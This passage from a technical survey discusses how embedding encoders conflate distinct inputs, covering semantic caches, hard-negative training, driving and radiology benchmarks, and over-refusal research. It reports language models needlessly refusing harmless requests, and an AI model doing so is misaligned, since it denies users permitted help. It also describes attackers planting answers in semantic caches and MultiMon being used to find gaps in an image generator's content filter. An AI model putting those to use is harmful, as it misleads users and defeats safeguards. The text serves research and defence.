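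Published advice on similarity thresholds often ignores the choice of encoder. Amazon Web Services' *Best practices* lists thresholds without naming an encoder. It describes 0.95 as strict, with a "very low" quality risk, and recommends it for medical, legal and financial applications. The instructions to withhold and to administer the study drug would count as a match at that threshold with the encoder Frias audited, though another encoder might separate them.

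Amazon's measurements suggest that stricter similarity thresholds don't make reused answers more reliable. AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* reports a test with 63,796 questions in which cached answers were 92.6% accurate at a threshold of 0.95 and 92.1% accurate at 0.99. Wrong cached answers fell from about 4.1% of all questions to 1.9%, but only because the share of questions answered from the cache fell from 56.0% to 23.5%.

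According to InfoQ, a customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" to a financial company's help system received instructions for closing an investment account. The developers then tested seven encoders on 1,000 banking questions. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the cache gave wrong answers to between 19.3% and 99.0% of the questions, depending on the encoder. Even with the best encoder, nearly a third of the cached answers were wrong. With the threshold tuned for each encoder, the cache still gave wrong answers to 13.4% to 27.2% of the questions.

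Changing the cache's contents helped more. The developers filled it in advance with 100 standard questions and 300 similar but distinct ones, and kept vague or misspelled questions out. Wrong answers fell to between 3.8% and 9.2%. The nearest stored question was now more often the right one, so the system relied less on the threshold to reject bad matches. Small qualifications still caused wrong matches. For example, "How do I buy stocks after hours?" matched the general question about buying stocks.

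### Caches that check the answers

Schroeder and colleagues' own cache, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored question. Sometimes it runs the language model even though a match is available, then compares the new answer with the stored one. From these comparisons it estimates the probability $p$ that the stored answer is correct at a given similarity. If the operator allows an error rate of $\delta$, the cache must run the model with a probability of at least

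$$\tau=\frac{(1-\delta)-p}{1-p}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $p=0.95$, this gives $\tau=0.8$, so the cache runs the model 80% of the time and reuses the stored answer the other 20%. Since 5% of the reused answers are wrong, the overall error rate is 1%. If $p$ is 0.99 or more, the cache can always reuse the answer.

The comparisons give vCache information that the similarity score lacks, but its formula for $p$ assumes that higher similarity makes a stored answer more likely to be correct. That assumption fails when a question's reversal scores higher than its paraphrases. The cache could then stay within its error limit only by rarely reusing the question's stored answer, which would save few model calls.

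*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) compared these approaches on five streams of questions with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A fixed threshold of 0.97 exceeded the limit in six of the 15 combinations of stream and limit, with error rates up to about ten times the limit. A threshold of 0.99 still exceeded it in five, with error rates up to about five times the limit. vCache stayed within the limit in 14.

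Setting a fixed threshold from a sample of real questions didn't reliably solve the problem. Cui and colleagues calibrated one on the first tenth of a stream where question types arrived one after another. The threshold kept errors within the 1% limit on that part, but the error rate was more than 11% by the end of the stream. Their cache, which keeps collecting comparisons and becomes stricter when errors accumulate, met the limit in all 15 combinations.

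*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the beginning of the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a language model generates the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of a fresh answer, and the cache compares them with the start of the stored answer. The second check is designed to stop attackers from planting answers that other users would receive. In the main tests of four kinds of attack, planted entries passed an ordinary gate 79% to 97% of the time. They passed both checks at most 4% of the time for three of the attacks, and 14% of the time for the fourth, which added misleading background text to the question. Harmless paraphrases still received the cached answer in 85% to 93% of cases.

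Those results concern answers that differ substantially from the correct one. The additional check is also a similarity gate, so two answers that differ by a single word could still pass, as could an answer that goes wrong only after the first 20 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also note that LaCache can miss wrong answers with similar wording. A language model that reads both questions could in principle catch such differences, but the one they tested took 4.4 seconds per match, which removes much of the benefit of a cache.

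Their experiments also suggest that cosine similarity misses useful information in the embeddings. They tested each method on a set of fluent planted questions, with the method set to reject about 5% of valid matches. A stricter cosine threshold blocked 24.0% of the planted entries, while a classifier trained on the two questions' embeddings blocked 61.5%. Adding the stored answer's embedding raised this to 76.3%.

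## Retraining encoders to separate the pairs

Developers can also use a mined category to generate training data. If an encoder conflates captions about few and many books, they can have a language model write thousands of such pairs, then train the encoder further to give the two captions in each pair more distinct embeddings. This often works for that category. In text search, though, such training has made encoders worse at finding relevant documents. A better encoder also doesn't by itself improve the systems built on the old one.

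### Adding captions that are almost right

An ordinary training batch rarely contains a caption that is nearly correct for an image, so hard-negative training adds one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this for charts in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*. They used a language model to turn questions and answers about each chart into captions, then did the same with wrong answers to make the hard negatives. One correct caption is "The number of anaemic children in Malawi in 1991 was 76.3%", and its hard negative changes the figure to 40.6%.

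In the notation of CLIP's loss, with $v_j^-$ as the embedding of the hard negative for caption $j$, the part of the loss for image $i$ becomes

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j\left(e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j}+e^{\alpha\,u_i\cdot v_j^-}\right)}$$

Suppose the Malawi chart has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.29 to the hard negative and 0.10 to every other caption in a batch of 64, with $\alpha$ at 100. Without hard negatives, the model gives the right caption a probability above 99.9999%, so training on this image barely changes the model. With the hard negative, the probability falls to $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and training pushes the two scores apart. The other half of the loss, which trains the model to match each caption to its image, stays the same because the false caption has no image.

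Liu and colleagues tested whether CLIP could pick the right caption from among hard negatives, which are wrong captions that closely resemble the right one. Averaged over six test sets, guessing would score 21.3% and the original CLIP scored 25.5%. Further training on about 8 million chart captions raised this to 41.5%, and adding hard negatives to the training raised it to 51.4%. The wrong captions in the test came from the same procedure as those in training, which probably inflates the last figure. By contrast, hard negatives didn't help CLIP on the left/right pairs in What'sUp, but the training data there contained far fewer relevant examples.

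Progress on one category doesn't necessarily extend to another. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives whose words are in the wrong order. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two ordinary CLIP models. NegCLIP scored 72.4% on a test of matching attributes to objects, while the ordinary models scored about 61% and 62%. On a test of negation, it scored 31.4%, worse than the ordinary models' 39.2% and 41.5% and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who retrains an encoder on one mined category should therefore rerun the search, because other categories may have got worse.

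### The cost to ordinary search

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, measured how much this training worsens a text encoder's search performance. They trained two versions of each of four encoders. One version was trained only on 100,000 search questions, each with a relevant and an irrelevant passage. The other was trained on a mixture that also included 23,857 near-misses, which were sentences altered by a negation, a swap of roles (such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"), or a reversed spatial relation. They then tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a collection of small search tasks. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and its maximum is 1.

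| Encoder | Questions only | With near-misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The three small encoders had similar results. The 40% drop comes from a single medium-sized encoder, which went from the best of the four to the worst. It's unclear whether larger encoders generally lose more or whether the training settings were a poor fit for this one.

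In return, the retrained encoders separated some near-misses better. Similarity fell considerably for negations and spatial reversals, but less clearly for swapped roles. No single similarity threshold would have separated all three kinds of near-miss from true matches.

The way Ralev and colleagues built their examples may have made the drop in search quality larger. Each near-miss example used the original sentence as both the query and its correct match, with the altered sentence as the wrong match. The encoder therefore saw many small edits that changed the meaning but none that preserved it. It could do well on these examples by treating every change of wording as a change of meaning, which would hurt a search engine. Frias's matched pairs suggest a more balanced mixture, in which each edit that changes the meaning comes with one of the same size that doesn't. The training runs were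 also short, typically about four minutes. Both versions trained for the same time, so the one with near-misses spent roughly a fifth of its training on them instead of on search questions. A better recipe might reduce search quality less than this one did.

### Does cosine scoring make the conflict unavoidable?

Ralev and colleagues expected a cost because of a geometric argument by Kang and colleagues, who claim that no encoder of CLIP's kind can represent scenes properly, however well someone trains it. The argument concerns encoders that give each input one vector of length 1 and compare vectors by cosine similarity. Simplified, it sets four conditions:

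- **Objects.** An image of a car and a ball is closer to the text "car" than to the name of an object that isn't there.
- **Attributes.** A red car with a black ball gets a different embedding from a black car with a red ball.
- **Positions.** Moving an object changes the embedding, and images with the same arrangement are closer than images with different ones.
- **Negation.** "Not a chair" is further from "chair" than from other texts, while "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are.

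The paper's abstract says that no two of these are compatible, but its proofs only set the first condition against each of the others. The proof for attributes begins by asking where an image of a car and a ball should go. It should be as close as possible to the car and the ball and as far as possible from everything else, and the best such position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1. A red car is likewise the car's vector plus a small amount of "red". An image of a red car and a black ball is then

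$$\text{car}+\text{ball}+\text{red}+\text{black},$$

with suitable weights. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the two images get the same embedding.

A similar calculation for negation puts "not a chair" exactly opposite "chair". The angle between "not a chair" and "not a penguin" is then the same as the angle between "chair" and "penguin", although far more pictures fit both negated descriptions than show both a chair and a penguin.

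These calculations find the position that maximises a particular sum of similarities. The conditions are weaker, since they only require some similarities to be larger than others, and a simple encoder can meet the first two together. Give it five coordinates, for car, ball, red, black and the pairing of colours with objects. Before rescaling, let it map the two scenes to

$$(1,\,1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.3)\quad\text{and}\quad(1,\,1,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.3),$$

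and let it give each scene's caption the same vector as its image. An image of the first scene then scores 1 with its own caption, 0.93 with the swapped caption, 0.62 with "car" and 0 with an object that isn't there. Negation has a similar solution. If every negated text also shares a common "not" direction, "not a chair" and "not a penguin" can be close to each other while each still points away from its own object.

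Kang and colleagues tested whether adding noise to the vectors would change their result, and the swapped scenes still had nearly identical vectors. But the noise was random, so it couldn't carry information about which colour belonged to which object.

The argument therefore works better as an explanation of what training tends to produce than as a proof that cosine similarity can't separate the pairs. If training mostly rewards identifying the right objects, an encoder gains little by using part of its vector to represent how they are combined. This fits Li and colleagues' result that LLaVA-1.5, used as an encoder and scored by cosine similarity, could tell left from right when it also received the question.

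### A separate limit on single vectors

A different result does prove a limit that no training can remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a search engine with $n$ documents that should be able to return any set of $k$ of them for some query. Each relevant document has to outscore each irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$. If all vectors have length 1 and $d$ dimensions, this is possible only if

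$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

In the proof, two queries with different results must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors can't overlap. These balls all lie inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which can hold only a limited number of them. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, returning every possible set of 100 requires at least 425 dimensions, and returning every set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

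Weller's theorem limits the number of different result sets an encoder can produce, not its ability to separate two particular inputs. An encoder that conflates "few" and "many" books needs only one consistent direction to tell them apart. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that the failures MultiMon found are permanent.

It doesn't fully explain the failures in Weller and colleagues' own benchmark either. LIMIT contains 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, and queries that ask who likes a given thing, each with two correct answers. Embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its first two results. Yet when Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, they solved the small version with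 12 dimensions, while the models had at least a thousand.

Training on similar queries barely helped, raising the share of correct documents in the top ten from almost zero to at most 2.8%. A model trained on the test queries themselves, however, could learn them. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports the same pattern on several datasets. Single-vector encoders learned their training queries but did poorly on new ones, even where better query vectors existed for the same documents. A model that keeps a vector for each token found almost every correct document, scoring 1.000 on its training queries and 0.998 on new ones.

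*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some search tasks, a single vector needs exponentially more numbers than a set of vectors does. The paper also introduces a shopping benchmark with queries like "black or cream, and denim or satin", but with seven to nine requirements. The fairest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both kinds of embedding from one network. After the same extra training, the multi-vector version found about twice as many of the correct products in its first two results as the single-vector version did.

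The theory doesn't fully explain this experiment either. Agarwal and colleagues note that each test query has only two correct products, so single five-dimensional vectors could in principle rank everything correctly. In these benchmarks, as in the geometric argument about CLIP, suitable vectors exist but training on text doesn't produce them.

### Comparing tokens in a second stage

Instead of making one vector do everything, a system can use it to find candidates and then check them more closely. Ralev and colleagues tested this with the 100 candidates whose embeddings were closest to the query's. For each candidate, the second stage compares every token of the query with every token of the text, which gives a table of similarities

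$$M_{ij}=\cos(q_i,c_j).$$

A verifier then turns this table into a score. The best-known method, MaxSim, takes the best match for each query token and averages the results. Multi-vector search models usually score documents this way. In Ralev's tests, MaxSim improved search results the most of any verifier when the encoder stayed fixed, but it gave near-misses almost the same scores as identical texts. Each word in "the dog bit the man" has a good match somewhere in "the man bit the dog", and MaxSim ignores where the match is. The multi-vector models that did well on LIMIT could therefore still conflate a sentence with its reversal.

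The table itself contains the positions. In the example, the match for "dog" moves from the second word to the fifth. A small neural network can learn to recognise these patterns, and the two that Ralev and colleagues tried gave near-misses much lower scores. Training the encoder together with one of them, a small transformer, improved search results the most and the most reliably.

The sentences in the near-miss test come from the same source as the training examples, and Frias's repairs for the drift guard showed how easily success on familiar texts can disappear on new ones. The reported results also show only how low the near-misses scored, not whether harmless paraphrases kept high scores, and a verifier that rejects both would be useless as a similarity gate.

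Kang and colleagues apply the same idea to images. Their dense similarity maps compare up to 30 text tokens with 197 image vectors, one for the whole image and 196 for its patches. They keep CLIP frozen and train a network with two convolutional layers on about 20,000 examples to score the maps. They also replace the rows for words such as "left of" and "not" with fixed random patterns, a different one for each meaning, because CLIP's vectors for these words were of little use. The table compares the version trained on COCO photographs with the CLIP model it uses.

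| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (Visual Genome) | 50% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Attributes (simple 3D shapes) | 25% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Spatial relations (What'sUp) | 25% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO) | 25% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
| Naming objects (Caltech101) | about 1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Naming flowers (Flowers102) | about 1% | 67.7% | 43.7% |

The gain on spatial relations is large, and two control experiments suggest that it depends on the maps. On a set of synthetic images, the maps reached 62.6%. Training CLIP itself on the same images gave 25.5%, and training a small network to score CLIP's two whole-input vectors gave 25.4%, no better than guessing. The hand-made rows also contributed, since the maps reached only 48.6% without them. A person or a language model has to identify the words that need such rows. When a language model did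 this, accuracy on two tests with more varied captions was 63.5% and 63.8%, compared with 50.8% and 60.2% for CLIP.

With the maps, accuracy at naming flowers fell by 24 percentage points, a much larger relative loss than the small text encoders had in search. And since the network has to score each image and caption together, a search engine would need more computation than before to compare a query with its whole collection. It could keep CLIP's ordinary score for finding candidates and use the maps only to check them, but the second stage can't recover an image that the first stage missed.

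### Re-weighting embeddings for negation

If an embedding already records a negation but gives it too little weight, changing the weights might be enough. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tried this without altering the encoder. The method uses sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negation. For each dimension $k$ of the embedding, Cao calculated how much more it contributes to the similarity with the paraphrase than to the similarity with the negation. If $\bar v_k$ is the average of this difference, after rescaling so that the largest is 1, the dimension gets the weight

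$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}},$$

where a larger $a$ gives more emphasis to the dimensions that help with negation.

Cao first tested whether a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to a version with a simple negation. With Cao's weights, average accuracy across eight general-purpose embedding models rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. The correlation with people's similarity ratings fell only slightly, from 0.866 to 0.857. Cao then used the same weights on a harder benchmark that combines negations with antonyms, where guessing would score 33.3%. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 61.0%, and two of the eight models hardly improved.

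Learning new weights from 200 examples of the harder benchmark raised the average from 59.2% to 73.7%. The embeddings evidently contained much more information about these negations than ordinary cosine similarity uses, as Alshehri and colleagues found for "no dog" in CLIP. But the best weights depend on the kind of negation, so developers need examples of the kind they care about.

Ordinary searches can keep using the original embeddings, so they are unaffected. The weights also work on embeddings that a system has already stored. However, Cao didn't test search. The simple negations also differed from the original by a word or so, while the paraphrases were freely worded, so some of the improvement may come from giving less weight to shared wording. It's uncertain how well the weights would handle closely worded paraphrases.

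The usual approach for CLIP is to train it on captions that contain negations. Alhamoud and colleagues, who created NegBench, did this in 2025. Encoders retrained this way have had mixed results in image generators, so they also have to be tested in the finished system.

### Does a better encoder improve the larger system?

Liu and colleagues then built vision-language models from their retrained versions of CLIP. They followed the LLaVA design with two language models (13 billion and 3.8 billion parameters) and finished training with 250,000 chart examples. The table gives average accuracy on ten chart and mathematics tests for models in which the encoder was also trained during the later stages.

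| Encoder | 13 billion | 3.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| CLIP trained on chart captions | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with hard negatives | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The retrained encoder raised the two models' scores by 2.6 and 5.0 points. Hard negatives account for 1.0 point of the first gain and 2.6 of the second, and the rest comes from the additional chart captions. Most of the larger model's gain was on three collections that both the encoder and the language model had trained on. Elsewhere, its scores changed by −0.9 to +1.9 points.

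These gains are small next to the improvement in CLIP's own matching score, which had doubled. The original CLIP limited the models built on it less than its matching score suggested. On yes/no questions about simple figures, CLIP matched captions no better than guessing, but the 13-billion-parameter model built on it answered 78.4% correctly with the encoder frozen. A randomly initialised encoder didn't work at all, so the information must have come from what CLIP had learned.

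To see whether more training would close the remaining gap, Liu and colleagues trained the larger model on up to 800,000 examples from one dataset at a time. After 50,000 to 100,000 examples, the retrained encoder led the original by more than 4 points on PlotQA, which has questions about scientific plots, and by more than 5 and 6 points on the easy and hard parts of DVQA, which covers bar charts. By the end, its lead was about 1 point on PlotQA and the easy part of DVQA, and 4 points on the hard part, because the language model had gradually learned to use what the original encoder provided. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports a similar pattern, in which mixing in DINOv2 features helped LLaVA much more than its better-trained successor.

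For a developer with little training data, a better encoder can therefore save a lot of work. When training data is plentiful, the encoder matters mainly for the hardest questions, where CLIP may have lost some of the detail or stored it in a form that is hard to extract.

In all these comparisons, the language model was trained to use the encoder it was tested with. None of them replaced the encoder in a finished model, and Tong and colleagues warned that such a model would usually need retraining too. A search engine would have to embed its whole collection again, since old and new vectors may not be comparable. Verifiers and re-weighting avoid this extra work by leaving the encoder unchanged, but they only improve the similarity score. That can help a search engine or a cache, but an image generator that takes CLIP's vectors as input would keep making the same mistakes.

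## Tests on safety-relevant behaviour

A generator that draws too many books on a shelf does little harm, but a driving system that confuses "stop" with "don't stop" could kill someone. Tong and colleagues tried to direct MultiMon at dangerous failures like this one, and others have since tested driving and medical models on similar distinctions.

### Steering MultiMon towards driving

Tong and colleagues steered the search towards failures that matter for self-driving cars. GPT-3.5 judged whether the difference between the captions in each conflated pair was relevant to driving, and only the relevant pairs went on to the language model that names categories, which named five. For each category, the table gives an example, the share of new pairs above the 0.88 similarity cut-off, and the share that GPT-3.5 judged relevant to driving.

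| Category | Example of a difference | Success rate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | a car is stopping or not stopping | 100% | 100% |
| Time | a car is turning left or will turn left | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | a car follows a truck closely or at a safe distance | 100% | 100% |
| Quantity | a car moves slowly or very slowly | 96.3% | 100% |
| Attributes of objects | a pedestrian or a cyclist crosses the street | 41.0% | 92.3% |
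| Average | | 87.5% | 98.5% |

Success here means only that the embeddings were similar, because Tong and colleagues did not test a driving system. They showed some faulty outputs from generators, including a car in the wrong lane and a video of a car running a red light, but they chose which examples to show. A self-driving car also works mainly from camera images, so conflated captions would affect it only indirectly, for example if it takes spoken instructions or its developers train it on generated scenes.

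The relevance figures are also generous, because GPT-3.5 both filtered the mined pairs and judged the new ones. CLIP usually separated the captions in the category most obviously important for safety, pedestrians and cyclists.

Tong and colleagues also left the search unchanged and asked for driving examples of the original fourteen categories. Of the resulting pairs, 74.6% succeeded and 95.0% were relevant. This version works even for subjects missing from the caption collections. For the game Pokémon Go, which came out after both collections, 66.9% of pairs succeeded.

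### Driving models and opposite instructions

Later tests of driving models cover some of the same distinctions, though they don't start from similar embeddings. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open vision-language models yes/no questions about road photographs, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They also asked a negated version and two paraphrases of each question. On the negated questions about bad weather, five models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%. It also had the best score on a second set of questions, about junctions, but that was only 56.8%.

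A model can score near 50% without ignoring the word "not". A model that ignored it would give the same answer to a question and its negation, so it would get exactly one of them right, and its accuracies on the two versions would add up to 100%. Moondream's add up to 96.7%, which is consistent with ignoring "not". LLaVA-OneVision's add up to 122.5%, so if both figures cover the same questions, it must have answered both versions correctly for at least 22.5% of them.

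The models also made the reverse mistake, giving different answers to paraphrases of the same question. Their answers agreed across paraphrases 78.5% to 87.1% of the time on the weather questions, but only 55.3% to 61.1% of the time on the junction questions, little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each answer.

In a further test, Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain or snow to clear-weather photographs. The models changed their answers in 13.4% to 39.3% of cases. It's hard to say how often they should have changed, since the weather affects the right answer to only some questions.

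*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving itself. It puts a model in the same simulated scene twice, with the same starting conditions but a different instruction each time. Both instructions are safe but they are incompatible, such as turning left and going straight on. As on MMVP, a model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so one that always turns left fails. Each model was tested on 64 pairs in three wordings each, or 192 paired tests. The best two of the six models each passed two (1.04%).

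You et al. emphasise that 93.2% of the successful runs had no successful counterpart. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models rarely succeeded, and even the most successful one carried out only 12.2% of its instructions. If success on one instruction were independent of success on the other, about 91% of the successes would still have lacked a successful counterpart.

Their tests on recorded drives are more convincing. On recordings from Waymo, the model DriveMA-2B planned a suitable path for 38.4% of the instructions, but for both instructions in only 1.2% of the pairs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on each instruction, and its successes had been independent, it would have managed both in about 15% of the pairs. In a separate comparison of 441 pairs, reversing the instruction shifted the reference path by 3.96 metres on average but shifted the paths that four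 models planned by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, which is erroneous agreement in the output of driving models.

It isn't clear whether the encoding of the instruction caused this. You and colleagues didn't measure how similar the instructions' internal vectors were, and a planner that learned to drive mostly from camera images might not use an instruction even if it is encoded well. Nobody seems to have shown that a search for similar embeddings can predict which instructions a driving model will confuse.

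Questions about a scene can't replace tests of driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models on both and found no significant correlation between the models' accuracy on the questions and the error in their planned paths.

### Confusable medical images

The most direct use of the search in a safety-critical field is in radiology. In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) adapted the search for CLIP-blind pairs to about 80,000 captioned radiology images. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 under BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on medical images, and at most 0.75 under DINOv2. GPT-4 then used each pair's captions to write a question with a different answer for each image. A radiologist revised the questions and rejected those that were wrong, irrelevant or badly written, leaving 176 pairs.

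A model again gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.6%, OpenAI's o1 21.6%, GPT-4o 18.8% and Claude 3 Opus 8.5%. Three medical models scored between 1.1% and 5.7%, although their training data included these images. GPT-4o gave the same answer for both images in 75% of the pairs.

The search found pairs on which complete medical models failed, and a radiologist confirmed that the questions mattered. But like MMVP, the benchmark has no control set of pairs that the encoder separates, so it is unknown how much the encoder contributed to the failures. The tested models are also old.

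*DoubleTake* (2026) reports that a method using retrieved reference images raised pair accuracy from 29.6% to 43.8% and cut the share of identical answers from 67% to 37%. Accuracy on single images rose only from 61.9% to 64.2%. The method reasons jointly about both images in a pair, which a radiologist's assistant reading one patient's scan couldn't do. The paper names Gemini 2.0 Pro as the baseline, but its three baseline figures are identical to those that Sepehri and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so part of the improvement may come from comparing two different models.

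Medical models also have trouble with negation, which is common in radiology reports (e.g. "no pneumothorax", meaning no collapsed lung). According to *CXR-ContraBench* (2026), these models often pick the right finding on a chest X-ray when none of the options is negated. But when the options include the negated form of a finding that is present, several strong models choose it, contradicting the image. Asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

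In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), retraining an encoder improved its retrieval accuracy for negated and mixed descriptions. The gain was about 10% with ordinary contrastive training and nearly 15% when each training example came with an opposite description and image. Both retrained encoders got slightly worse at positive descriptions. The test set had only 70 images, so these differences amount to a few images each.

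### Does the search help defenders or attackers?

People with bad intentions can use a list of failures too. Tong and colleagues also used MultiMon's categories to find gaps in an image generator's content filter, and they sent the company their results before publishing.

They argue that the method nevertheless favours defenders. A developer has to find every failure, and so benefits more from a systematic search than an attacker, who needs only one and gains little from finding more. Companies that host a model can also search their users' real requests, whereas outsiders have only public collections. Finally, they point to a long-standing view in computer security that keeping flaws secret doesn't protect a system, because attackers find them anyway.

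The argument about user requests is a good one for hosted systems, but it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. The developer of such a model may never see a request and can't withdraw a faulty version. Tong and colleagues chose a hosted generator for their test partly because its owner could update it. Even for a hosted system, finding a failure helps a defender only if someone fixes it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that most generators would need retraining to benefit from a corrected encoder.

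### From encoders to language models

Chatbots and agents raise a different problem, because a language model has no single vector that carries the whole input. It computes a vector for every token at every layer, and can draw on all earlier tokens when it writes a new one. Two prompts might have nearly the same vector at the last token in some layer and still lead to different answers.

A search for erroneous agreement therefore has to compare either these internal vectors, known as hidden states, or the model's outputs. Comparing hidden states means choosing a layer and a position, and this choice may affect the result. Comparing outputs is closer to the original argument, but it requires running the model and deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Tong and colleagues believe their approach could in principle work for language models, but they leave finding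 an efficient method to later work.

*ProbeLLM* starts from outputs. It takes questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, using web searches and Python to check the right answers. To decide which question $v$ to vary next, among those derived from a question $u$, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

Here $\hat p(v)$ is the share of variations on $v$ that the tested model got wrong, and $N$ is the number of variations tried so far. The first term favours questions whose variations often cause errors, and the second favours questions that the search has hardly explored. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

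Twelve models got between 31% and 90% of the resulting questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. These figures are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, because the program looks for errors. The number of distinct groups of errors is more informative. For four models, *ProbeLLM* found 10 to 19 groups, compared with 2 to 6 in the errors from the existing benchmarks.

Embeddings of the questions alone mostly group failures by topic, which mixes errors with different causes, so *ProbeLLM* also embeds information about each error. To name the groups, it gives a model some of the failures alongside the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. MultiMon gives its language model only conflated pairs, so that model has no comparable evidence of where a category ends.

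*ProbeLLM*'s clustering left 32% to 51% of errors outside any group for the five models with published figures. More importantly, the method uses only questions with checkable answers, so it can't detect dishonesty or needless refusal without another way to decide what counts as a mistake.

### Pairs of harmless and harmful requests

Needless refusal is the best-studied case of a language model confusing two kinds of request. A model that should decline to help with violence may also decline to translate a sentence that mentions violence. To measure this, researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and check whether the model responds to the two differently.

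*OVERT* (2025) tests whether image generators accept harmless prompts and reject harmful ones. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. A language model rewrote a sample of 1,800 into harmful counterparts, of which 1,785 remained after checking. Because the test includes both kinds of prompt, a generator can't do well by refusing everything.

*The Safety Operator* (2026) matches its pairs more closely. It adds 200 new pairs to 100 existing ones. Both requests in each new pair are 12 to 14 words long and share their main topic words. Models refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless requests. The rate is this high partly because the paper left out requests with an openly protective purpose, which models almost never refuse.

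The choice of what to match matters as much here as it did for similarity gates. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) changes as few words as possible within each pair, but this does not guarantee a stricter test. One pair asks how to teach children to use firearms and how to teach them to use computers. A model can tell these apart by a single noun, without understanding what makes a request harmful.

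The label on a request is also a weak guide to how a model will respond. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled "malicious", only 1,535 of the 41,944 responses (3.7%) were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that led to a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so for exactly one and only 18 for all seven. So even a perfect list of confusable requests would have to be checked on each model separately. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and no other model did, which is some evidence that related models share failures.

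**What hidden states show.** Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmless requests because it represents them as harmful. They used tasks such as translating a sensitive sentence or judging its sentiment. At each layer they averaged the hidden states for three groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it refused, and harmless ones that it answered. If $\mu$ stands for these averages, the two directions

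$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}},\qquad v=\mu_{\text{harmless, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}$$

should be nearly parallel if the model simply mistakes the harmless requests for harmful ones. Their cosine similarity levelled off at about 0.41, so there is some overlap, but not much. A needlessly refused translation request lay close to translation requests that the model had answered. What separated the hidden states most clearly was the task, not whether the model refused.

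This is a problem for a search for similar hidden states. It would place a refused request next to an answered one of the same kind without showing that the model treats them differently.

Maskey and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell correct refusals from needless ones, and it did so almost perfectly from the first layers. They warn that it may have relied on differences in wording, since the two groups of prompts came from different datasets. Matched pairs like those in *The Safety Operator* would be a fairer test.

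The distinction between lost and unread information also applies here. *Minionese* (2026) trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests by their hidden states in many languages. In better-resourced languages, the AUROC was at least 0.85 in all three models, even under conditions where harmful responses became more common, so the information was present but the models didn't always use it. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers were close to chance in the late layers, which is more like what happens when an encoder conflates harmful and harmless requests. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that recognising harm and refusing correspond to partly separate directions in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which diverge most in the late layers.

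### Two ways to get a pair wrong

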